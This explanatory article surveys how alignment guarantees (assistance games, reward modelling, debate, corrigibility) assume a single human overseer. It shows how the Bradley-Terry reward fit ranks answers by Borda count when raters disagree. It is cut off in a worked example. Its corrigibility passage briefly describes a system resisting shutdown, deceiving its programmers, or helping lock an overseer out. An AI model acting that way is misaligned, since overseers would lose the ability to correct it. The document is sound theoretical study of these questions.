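# Which AI alignment guarantees assume a single, unified human overseer

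## What is the single-principal assumption, and where does it enter?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In much of its theory, researchers model a human and a machine mathematically, then prove that under stated conditions the machine will learn what the human wants, give useful help, or accept shutdown. Most of these models contain exactly one human, usually written H, with one fixed set of preferences. But the systems that companies build take input from many people. Paid raters judge a language model's answers during training, and millions of users then question it for their own purposes. Applying a theorem about H to all these people requires an extra premise, the *single-principal assumption*, that all human input comes from one person, or from people who share one set of preferences and differ only by random error.

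Human raters often disagree about which AI answer is better, which challenges the single-principal assumption. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of human ratings and found disagreement in about 39% of the answer pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers attributed most of these disagreements to taste rather than error. For example, when a prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, raters split between a 356-word answer that went through the considerations and a 53-word answer that left the matter to personal taste.

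Picture two of these raters, Ana and Ben. Ana likes thorough answers and picks the long one nine times in ten. Ben likes brevity and picks it one time in ten. Engineers usually turn such choices into a *reward function*, a rule that gives each answer a number saying how good it is, and they usually do it with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers answer x to answer y with probability

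$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}.$$

If one person chooses this way, enough comparisons determine the difference in reward exactly, as the logarithm of the odds. For Ana, the long answer's reward is higher by ln 9, about 2.2, and for Ben it is lower by the same amount. The theorem is about a single human, so it applies to each of them separately. If we pool their data, the long answer wins half the time, and the difference becomes ln 1, which is zero. The calculation still works, but its result describes someone who doesn't care about length, and both Ana and Ben do.

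A *principal* is a person on whose behalf an AI system should act, and an *overseer* is a person whose feedback, demonstrations, verdicts or commands steer it. Ana, hired to rate answers, is an overseer. The customer who later asks about necklaces is a principal, and a user who both asks and rates is both. The word "principal" comes from economics, where it means someone who delegates a task to an agent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses the word broadly, to include developers, companies, users and people affected by a system they never interact with, and concludes that a model can be well aligned relative to one principal and misaligned relative to another.

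### One payoff, one source, one voice

Theorems seldom list the single-principal assumption among their premises. It usually sits in the definitions, in one of three forms.

*One payoff* means that the human and the machine share a single objective. This is the basis of assistance games, in which a machine maximises a human's reward that it doesn't initially know and learns from the human's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the original version as a two-player game with "identical payoffs". The human knows a parameter θ that describes what is worth having, the machine has only a probability distribution over θ, and both receive the same reward at every step. Much of the framework's appeal is that this shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, so nobody has to program in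 either behaviour.

In the running example, the robot makes office supplies, and θ is the weight a person gives paperclips relative to staples. If Ana's θ is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1, a batch of 90 paperclips is worth 81 to her and 9 to him. The robot is supposed to receive "the human's reward", which is undefined when the two humans' rewards differ.

*One source* means that all the data come from one set of preferences. Two families of results need this. Reward modelling trains a reward function on human judgements, typically comparisons like those about the necklace, and then trains an AI system to score well on it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth, even though some of the conflicts would remain however often each person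 was asked again. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from someone's behaviour which rewards would make their actions sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote the standard definition of the task, which is to determine "the reward function being optimized". There may be no such function if two drivers with different aims supplied the recordings.

*One voice* means that there is a single verdict or command to act on. Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the human judge in its main theorem with a function H that reads a statement and returns one bit, true or false. One debater chooses arguments to make H return 1, the other to make it return 0, and the proof works backwards from that final bit. If two such functions return different bits on the same transcript,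 neither debater has won, and the debaters have no defined goal.

Corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers, also assumes a single principal. Nate Soares and co-authors gave the best-known criteria in 2015, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates them: the system should tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, should not deceive them, should tend to repair broken safety measures, and should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it later. The criteria refer to "programmers" in the plural but treat them as one party. If one programmer wants to install a change that would lock a colleague out, a system that helps meets the first criterion but violates the last, because the colleague can no longer correct it.

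Some results need more than one of these premises. Assistance games assume one source as well as one payoff, since the robot updates its beliefs from one person's actions. The off-switch game is a small assistance game in which a machine chooses whether to act, switch itself off or let a human decide. It assumes one payoff and one voice.

### The replacement test

We can test how much a guarantee depends on the single-principal assumption by replacing the human H throughout its statement with several people, H₁, …, Hₙ, who differ systematically rather than randomly. We then check whether the new statement is still meaningful and, if so, whether it is still true.

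Many guarantees written for one overseer have no definite truth value when applied to several. For example, "the robot maximises H's reward" becomes "the robot maximises the reward of H₁, …, Hₙ", which is incomplete until someone supplies an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns several people's preferences, votes or commands into one. The guarantee may then be true under one rule and false under another, so any verdict on it has to name the rule. A system can contain an aggregation rule even if its designers never specified one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues that the loss functions used to train AI systems on human preferences already work as voting rules, often without anyone having examined them as such.

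The number of stakeholders, n, can be smaller than the number of people involved. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) allow an institution to count as a single stakeholder if it is internally aligned and organised enough for an AI system to model it as one human. They leave open the research question of when this condition holds. A company that resolves its internal disagreements and gives the AI system one agreed policy meets the assumption, but it has to do the aggregation itself.

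### Rules for combining preferences

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of aggregation rules. Suppose five raters rank three answers to the necklace question: the long one (L), the short one (S), and a question about the recipient (Q). Three raters rank them L, S, Q, and the other two rank them S, Q, L.

*Majority rule* compares two options and picks the one that more than half the people prefer. L beats both S and Q by three to two, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*, the option that wins every such contest. *Borda count* ranks options by how often each wins against the others. Five raters compare each answer with its two rivals, so each answer is judged ten times. S wins seven of its judgements, L six and Q two. Borda count therefore puts S first, although a majority prefers L to S. Halpern and colleagues describe how Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable options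 over ones with narrower but stronger backing, and its critics complain that it rewards blandness.

*Average utility* is the mean, over everyone concerned, of how good an outcome is for each. It depends on intensity, which rankings do not record:

| | Three raters: L, S, Q | Two raters: L, S, Q | Mean for L | Mean for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority nearly indifferent between L and S | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
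| Majority strongly prefers L | 10, 1, 0 | 8, 10, 9 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

The rankings are the same in both rows, so majority rule and Borda count each give the same result for both. Average utility is highest for S in one row and for L in the other.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out and then criticises the usual argument for adding up utilities, a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI system obey the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, people hold common beliefs, and the system prefers x to y whenever everybody does, then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions. The theorem does not fix the weights, so Harsanyi argued separately for equal ones, on the grounds that a chooser who might turn out to be anybody should count everybody alike. The sum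 also presupposes that one person's utility of 10 is comparable with another's, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot supply.

Majority rule can fail to produce a ranking even when each rater's preferences are consistent. Suppose Ana ranks the answers L, S, Q, Ben ranks them S, Q, L, and a third rater, Chloe, ranks them Q, L, S. Ana and Chloe prefer L to S, Ana and Ben prefer S to Q, and Ben and Chloe prefer Q to L. There is no Condorcet winner, meaning an answer that beats each of the others by majority vote. This is a *majority cycle*, or Condorcet paradox, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that it can arise when several evaluators compare AI answers. Borda count doesn't resolve the cycle here, because each answer wins three of its six pairwise judgements, leaving all three tied. A proof that relies on H having a ranking therefore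 cannot simply replace H with "the majority". A cycle needs at least three options, so a vote on a single yes-or-no question cannot produce one.

### Survives, degrades or vanishes

A guarantee *survives* the replacement if it holds for H₁, …, Hₙ without being weakened. For example, a guarantee that no answer will exceed 400 words survives trivially, because it does not depend on anyone's preferences.

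A guarantee *degrades* if it holds in a measurably weaker form. For example, when raters choose between two answers and are never indifferent, a machine that knows their preferences can always satisfy a single rater. With three raters, majority rule guarantees that it satisfies at least two, and with 101, at least 51. As the odd number of raters grows, the guaranteed share falls towards one half but never reaches it.

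A guarantee *vanishes* if it becomes false or undefined. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic give an example in passing in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They describe alignment as the overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes, and call an agent maximally aligned with another if its only desire is to see the other's desires satisfied. That is at least conceivable for one human, but they write that it is "very likely" that a single AI cannot manage it for any two different humans, since the two will have some conflicting desires. The uncertainty is over whether two people's desires conflict. Once Ana ranks L above S and Ben ranks S above L, no single ranking can agree fully with both. Askell, Bai and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a user who asks for help with a bomb to use against others. They leave open how a system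 should combine different people's rankings, and ask developers to be aware of whom they are making an assistant helpful to.

### Why assume one person?

Researchers who made the assumption often said so. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) excluded the questions of whose preferences to use and how to trade them off from their scope, and described their setting as "aligning a single agent to a single user". They held that, given enough feedback, the method was agnostic about what the user prefers, but this claim covers any user taken one at a time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned a robot serving several humans with competing objectives as an interesting extension.

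Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish most explicitly between single-principal and multi-principal alignment. The prevailing view takes the first to mean maximising the satisfaction of one person's preferences, and the second to mean doing the same for people's aggregate preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common form of reward modelling for language models, was designed for a single human, but developers now almost always run it on data from many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject both parts of the prevailing view. One person's preferences change over time and conflict between contexts, so even H is an idealisation.

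They also observe that raters often judge answers against a criterion, such as how well a response follows instructions, and that people who want different things can still share a criterion. This supports the one-source premise, but how much is doubtful, because in the collection where Zhang and colleagues found 24% of pairs in dispute, the raters had all received the same instruction, to score overall helpfulness from 1 to 5.

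The best defence of the assumption is that it isolates a problem that is already hard enough. Critch and Krueger grant that delegation from one human to one system is conceptually simpler, and that getting a machine to do what even a single person wants remains difficult in many domains. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, attribute the field's "one-to-one" focus partly to the size of the technical challenge, and allow that solving that case may be a stepping stone. The assumption is also useful because impossibility results carry over from one human to many, although positive guarantees do not. A group of people with identical preferences can be treated mathematically as one person, so a method that fails for one person even with unlimited data cannot work for every group.

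Critch and Krueger doubt that the single-overseer case would last. Once one person can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control, and its creators, who agreed while the stakes were low, may come to disagree about how to use it. Optimists can answer that people settle such matters by non-technical means, as governments did when they signed the Montreal Protocol 14 years after the discovery that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Pessimists can point to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, which arose from trading algorithms that competing owners were running in the same market. Critch and Krueger decline to predict which precedent the many-person case will follow, and recommend working out its technical side before anyone needs it.

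## How does systematic disagreement differ from noise, and can data tell them apart?

*Noise* is variation in answers that would appear even if one person answered the same question again. *Systematic disagreement* is stable differences between people that remain no matter how often each person answers. The single-principal assumption allows for noise but not systematic disagreement, so we need to know how much of each is in real data.

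Suppose every rater slightly prefers the long necklace answer and picks it 60% of the time. In 100 votes from different raters, the long answer's share will typically be about five percentage points away from 60%, and in 10,000 votes about half a point away. The random errors cancel, and the share approaches a preference that every rater has. Now suppose half the raters are like Ana and half are like Ben. The share approaches 50% just as quickly, but no rater has that preference. More votes make the estimate more precise, but the preference being estimated may not be one that any rater has.

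### Three quantities behind one vote

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what votes can reveal about the source of a disagreement. Its model treats one question at a time. For the choice between the long answer (L) and the short one (S), a preference for L counts as +1, a preference for S as −1, and no strict preference as 0. The zero covers ties, refusals and answers that a person finds impossible to compare.

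Each rater has a stable type z, which stands for anything lasting that affects their answers, such as taste, values or a way of reading the instructions. A rater of type z has no strict preference with probability a(z), and m(z) is the mean score they would give if they answered many times. Ana picks L nine times in ten, so her mean score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and Ben's is −0.8. Three quantities then describe the whole group:

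$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(Z)], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m(Z)) = \mathbb{E}[m(Z)^2] - \mu^2, \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(Z)].$$

The aggregate preference, μ, is the average of people's mean scores. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of those mean scores across people, so it excludes inconsistency in a single rater's answers. α is the share of answers with no strict preference. In a group that is half Anas and half Bens, μ is 0, τ is 0.64 and α is 0.

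Most preference data come from forced choices, in which raters must pick one answer even if they have no preference. The model assumes that they then toss a fair coin. It also assumes that the votes are anonymous, so that nobody can tell which ones came from the same rater. The proportion of votes for L is then (1 + μ)/2, which depends on neither τ nor α. Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous forced choices determine μ and leave the other two quantities free to take any non-negative values that satisfy

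$$|\mu| + \alpha \le 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \mu^2 + \alpha + \tau \le 1.$$

If someone has no preference a fraction a of the time, their mean score m can be no further from zero than 1 − a, and averaging this over everyone gives the limit on α. Squaring a number between −1 and 1 never takes it further from zero, so the average of m² is also at most 1 − α, and subtracting μ² gives the limit on τ. To show that every value within the limits can occur, the proof mixes two groups that have the same μ and α. In one group everybody is alike, so τ is zero. In the other, people may differ from each other but each person's response never changes, so τ is as large as possible. Varying the proportions of the two groups produces every value of τ in between.

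If 70% of votes go to L, for example, μ is 0.4. The share with no strict preference could be anything from 0 to 0.6, and if it is 0, persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.84. More votes of the same kind don't narrow these ranges. An and Du describe a related result for groups with different preferences, whose two-way labels mix so that no analysis can separate them without extra information. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that anonymous comparisons also don't reveal people's average reward. Pooled demonstrations raise a similar difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning.

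It is generous to assume that undecided raters choose as if by flipping a fair coin. Suppose that of 100 raters, 30 prefer L, 30 prefer S, and 40 have no preference and click whichever answer is on the left. If L is on the left, it wins 70 to 30 although μ is zero. When undecided raters lean one way by an unknown amount, the votes no longer determine even μ. Showing the answers in random order would fix this bias, but not a habit of clicking the longer answer when in doubt.

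### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question separates wavering from firm differences. A rater with mean score m gives different answers on two independent occasions with probability (1 − m²)/2. Two raters drawn at random give different answers with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Averaging the first expression over all raters and subtracting it from the second gives

$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

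The gap between disagreement across people and disagreement within a person is therefore half the persistent component. Four groups that all split 50/50 illustrate this:

| Group | Two people differ | One person's two answers differ | Choose "no preference" if offered | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies like a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Half like Ana, half like Ben | 50% | 18% | 0% | 0.64 |
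| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 |

The calculation needs only a small table of labels. Suppose 100 raters compare L with S, then do so again a few weeks later:

| | Second answer L | Second answer S |
|---|---|---|
| First answer L | 60 | 10 |
| First answer S | 10 | 20 |

Twenty of the 100 raters changed their answer, so disagreement within a person is 20%. L received 70% of the votes both times, so two different people disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. The gap is 22 percentage points, and doubling it gives τ = 0.44. That is about half of the 0.84 that a 70/30 vote allows, so this group has a good deal of both noise and systematic disagreement. (The estimate is slightly low on average because squaring an uncertain mean inflates it, but with 100 raters the error is under 0.01.)

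Estimating τ for a single question takes many people. Saravanan and colleagues' bounds guarantee an estimate within 0.1, with 95% confidence, from roughly 3,500 repeated pairs and 14,000 separate votes. These bounds are conservative, and ordinary sampling error suggests that about 400 repeated pairs would usually be enough if separate votes were plentiful. But a typical pair of AI answers gets only a handful of ratings. The practical solution is to repeat a few questions out of many and average the gaps, which gives half the average τ across those questions.

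The repeat test also assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's type. A rater who remembers a random first answer and repeats it can appear to hold a stable view, which inflates τ. A rater who sincerely changes their mind between answers appears noisy. Copying is a bigger problem when the delay between answers is short, and changes of mind are a bigger problem when it is long.

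Repeating questions cannot distinguish people whose preferences fluctuate from people who have none, as the first and last rows of the table of groups show. Adding an "abstain" or "no preference" option separates them, because the share who choose it is α. But that option alone cannot distinguish a group of coin-tossers from two firm camps, since neither group uses it. Only repeats and abstention together determine all three quantities. Raters who find two answers equally good and raters who cannot compare them would both press a single abstain button, so telling them apart takes two buttons.

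The distinction affects what engineers should do about a close vote. Averaging is reasonable if the cause is noise, while tailoring answers to the user may be better if the cause is stable taste. A high α is a reason to ask more questions before training on the result. Saravanan and colleagues simulated 360 questions, a third of each kind, with matching votes. A rule that used only the votes did no better than chance at choosing the right response, while a rule that also had enough repeats and abstentions reliably chose correctly. They generated the answers from their own model, so this checks their algebra but is not evidence about human raters.

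### How much real disagreement is stable?

Most studies of human raters measure how often raters disagree with each other, but not how often the same rater would repeat a judgment. Zhang and colleagues, who attributed most disputes to taste, had four raters for each pair of answers in one collection and three to five in the other. They read a sample of the disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories, allowing several causes per pair. Differences over length appeared in 38% of disputes in one collection and 44% in the other, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. These causes make stable differences plausible, since someone who dislikes long answers today probably will next week. But the researchers inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the raters to judge the same pairs again, so some who chose a short answer might have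 chosen the long one on another day.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar data. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this figure as a practical ceiling for any model trained on the labels and attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous cases. That would be right if each expert's judgments varied at random, but if the experts differed in stable ways, a model that knew which expert was judging could exceed the ceiling. Disagreement of 28.6% between experts is consistent with an average τ anywhere from 0 to about 0.57, so one label per expert on each pair cannot show which explanation is correct.

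Collecting ratings from large groups can partly substitute for repeated ratings from the same people, because averaging within each group reduces noise but preserves stable differences between groups. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers on a scale from 1 to 100 with the numbers hidden. The rankings of the models varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation could be chance, since rankings from samples of 100 people were noisy, and some could reflect the different topics that people raised.

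To control for topic, Kirk and colleagues also looked at clusters of nearly identical prompts, including one on whether God exists that came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People's ratings still differed when the prompt was effectively the same. Topic alone therefore can't explain the differences, but noise still might, and the researchers acknowledge that a sliding scale adds some noise to each person's ratings.

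Studies that ask people to repeat comparisons of AI answers are rarer, and they show that people often change their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them, or 68%. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, which should have made consistency easier. Switching to "about the same" counted as a change. We cannot calculate τ from this experiment because each participant judged a different set of answers.

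*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the longest follow-up, brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years and showed them the statements they had written about how an AI should behave. 92% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences, though 47% made edits, mostly small ones. Broad wishes therefore seem stable, although people may be inclined to endorse their own words. Particular choices were less consistent. When participants both scored and ranked four models after the same conversations, they ranked their highest-scored model first only 69% of the time.

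The same experiment tested whether individual differences were useful for training. On a 100-point scale, a model tuned to each participant's earlier ratings scored 5.8 points higher than the untuned model, and a model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings scored 4.3 points higher, so tailoring added about 1.5 points. Stable differences may be modest on ordinary requests, or this training method may have been poor at learning them from limited data, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

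Stable disagreement is easiest to see when one study measures both agreement between raters and each rater's consistency over time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. Raters agreed little about similarity of meaning, scoring 0.33 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But when raters saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. The raters seem to have applied different standards consistently, although judging similarity is a different task from stating a preference.

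### When several answers are acceptable

There is less evidence about the third quantity, α, because many studies don't let people decline to choose. The memory experiment did, and 18% of the judgments the researchers kept were "about the same". A forced choice would have turned these into votes. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for the term "variation" instead of "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all be right.

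Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tested this with 20 Malaysian participants. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, accepting or rejecting each of three AI answers separately. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority approval, and in 70% of individual judgments a participant accepted more than one. Their examples include the date of Malaysia's independence, for which either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed, can be acceptable. Chua and colleagues argue that forcing people to choose one answer can create a winner where they would have accepted several.

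The 79% figure mainly shows that people accept many of the answers they see. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and raters who accepted answers at random at that rate would produce two or more majority-approved answers on about 80% of prompts. People can also accept two answers and still prefer one. Ana might accept both a short answer and a long one, but choose the long one nine times in ten. The study shows that a vote for one answer isn't necessarily a vote against the other, but it does not measure α.

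### Labels without a settled preference

A more basic objection is that many labels do not reflect a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people's answers to some political questions had little relation to their earlier answers. *Position* distinguishes genuine preferences from three other sources of labels. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A *measurement artifact* arises from the task itself, for example when a rater misreads it.

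Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM data for pairs of ratings that one person had given to the same or very similar material. In 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. This breakdown covers only inconsistent repeats, so it does not imply that most PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. PRISM participants also saw up to four opening answers side by side, so the score for a greeting may have depended on the other answers shown.

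Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. Excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency isn't just symmetric noise. The scale could explain part of this difference, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

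This objection complicates the split between noise and systematic disagreement. Non-attitudes fit the model fairly well, because they show up as noise in repeated forced choices and as abstentions when people can abstain. Constructed preferences fit less well, because a rater who sees the same wording may construct the same answer each time and appear to have a firm view that a rewording would overturn. Repeating the question in different words would catch this. But someone who picks an answer in 75% of contexts may be weighing real considerations differently each time, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be defensible.

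Repeat tests cannot detect when raters understand the question differently but consistently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both will give stable answers, and their differences will count towards τ even if they would agree once someone explained the criterion. Saravanan and colleagues also concede that τ measures how much people's answers differ persistently, not whether the differences reflect values. Testing that requires other methods, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the instructions.

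Any stable difference between raters, whatever its cause, breaks a theorem's assumption that the data come from one source. Two raters who consistently apply different meanings of "helpful" break it just as Ana and Ben do. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Clearer instructions can remove a difference in interpretation, but a difference in taste calls for an aggregation rule or separate answers for different people.

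## What does a reward model learn when annotators want different things?

The standard way of fitting a reward model contains an implicit rule for aggregating raters' preferences. The method works for a single rater, so it helps to find the rule by starting there and identifying which step fails when more raters are added.

### The guarantee for one person

Suppose Ana has a true reward R(x) for every answer x and chooses between answers as the Bradley-Terry model describes. If σ(t) stands for the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), she prefers x to y with probability σ(R(x) − R(y)). Engineers can't observe R. They start with a trial reward function r and adjust it until it makes her actual choices as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. With unlimited data, this amounts to minimising the loss

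$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[P(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma(r(x) - r(y))\big],$$

where x and y are random draws from the pool of answers that raters compare, and P(x ≻ y) is the share of their contests that x wins.

For any one pair, the loss is smallest when σ(r(x) − r(y)) equals P(x ≻ y). All of Ana's choices come from R, so setting r = R achieves this for every pair. If the comparisons link all the answers, the only other functions that do so are R plus a constant, which leaves the differences between rewards unchanged. Maximum likelihood therefore recovers everything about Ana's reward that her choices depend on.

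*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, with limited data, the total squared error in the fitted reward differences stays below a bound set by the variety of reward functions under consideration and the confidence required. The average error per comparison therefore shrinks as data accumulate. One line of the proof replaces every choice probability with σ(R(x) − R(y)), using the same function R throughout. This step assumes a single principal, because choices pooled from different annotators may not come from any single R.

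### Why a mixture of raters doesn't behave like one rater

In the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) equals the difference in reward, so log-odds add up along a chain: the figure for answer 3 over answer 1 must equal the figure for 3 over 2 plus the figure for 2 over 1. Pooling two people's votes averages their probabilities, and this generally breaks the addition. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which one rater assigns the three answers rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the other assigns 1, 2 and 4:

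| Contest | First rater | Second rater | Pooled votes | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 beats 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.000 |
| 3 beats 2 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 80.6% | 1.424 |
| 3 beats 1 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 91.7% | 2.398 |

Under a single reward function, the last figure would be 2.424. The mismatch is small, but more data won't remove it, and it occurs even though both raters rank the answers in the same order. Sharper disagreement produces a larger mismatch. In the majority cycle in Ana, Ben and Chloe's votes, each answer beats the next by two votes to one. The log-odds around the cycle add up to about 2.08, but under any single reward function they would add up to zero.

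Software can still fit a reward model to data from annotators who want different things, but the argument that the fitted values recover some person's reward no longer applies, so we need another account of what they mean.

### The fitted reward follows Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, which here is the probability that a random rater prefers an answer to a random alternative from the pool. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer its own score.

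The proof has two steps. At the minimum of the loss, raising or lowering any one answer's reward slightly makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to r(x) is zero. Working out that derivative gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(x) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(x \succ z)\big] = \mathrm{Borda}(x).$$

The left side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for x, and the right side is x's actual average win rate. For the second step, define f(t) as the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all alternatives z. The function f is the same for every answer and always increases with t. Since Borda(x) = f(r(x)), an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher fitted reward, and vice versa.

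Neither step depends on who cast the votes. If Ana cast them all, her Borda ranking is the same as her reward ranking, and the original guarantee holds again. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the first step to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it before Bradley and Terry. *Direct Alignment* extends the ranking result to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

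Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem with simulated choices among options numbered from 0 to 1. An option numbered below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. An option numbered 0.8 or more was worth twice its number to half the population and nothing to the other half, so its average value still equaled its number. The fitted rewards closely followed Borda count and differed from the average values. The option numbered 1 had the highest average value, but its Borda count was 0.55, lower than the 0.60 of the option numbered 0.5.

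Random variation between people does less damage. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, under a mild extra condition, the fitted ranking matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each. Differences in taste usually aren't independent across answers. If Ana values one long answer more than most people do, she probably values the next one more too.

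### Three camps and the medium summary

*Direct Alignment* gives an example about summaries that shows how far Borda count and average reward can diverge. The population consists of three equal camps. One strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones, and the third mildly prefers medium ones:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Camp B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
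| Camp C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

When raters compare a medium summary with a long one, members of camp A choose medium 4.7% of the time, and members of camps B and C choose it 73.1% of the time. Medium gets 50.3% of the votes overall. By symmetry, it also gets 50.3% of the votes against short, while short and long tie. Medium therefore has the highest Borda count and the highest fitted reward, although its average reward is the lowest.

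This happens because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A camp that prefers medium by one unit moves its vote 23 percentage points above an even split. Camp A prefers long by three units, but its vote moves only 45 points the other way. Together, two camps with the milder preference contribute 46 points, enough to outweigh Camp A.

The pooled votes in this example also fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. A single rater with rewards of 0 for short, 0.013 for medium and 0 for long would produce the same percentages. Engineers who test how well their model fits would find nothing wrong, even though the data come from people with strong, opposite tastes.

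A reward gap of 0.013 can have a large effect if training pushes hard enough towards high rewards. In the idealised form that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the system's original probability of giving an answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the push. At β = 10, the gap raises the odds of a medium summary against a long one by 14%. At β = 100, it raises them to about 3.6 times their original value.

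### The ranking depends on which answers raters compare

The mix of answers in the pool affects how quickly the reward model learns. With several raters instead of one, it also affects what the model eventually learns, because the model then ranks answers by Borda count, which is their win rate against the other answers in the pool.

In the necklace example, three raters rank the long answer (L) first, the short one (S) second and the question (Q) third, and two rank them S, Q, L. L wins 60% of its votes against each rival, while S wins 40% against L and 100% against Q. If L and S appear equally often, L has the higher Borda count when Q makes up less than a fifth of the pool, and S does when Q makes up more than a fifth. The raters' rankings are the same in both cases, and Q never has the highest Borda count.

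Much smaller changes can be enough. *Direct Alignment* describes two equally common types of rater with these rewards:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

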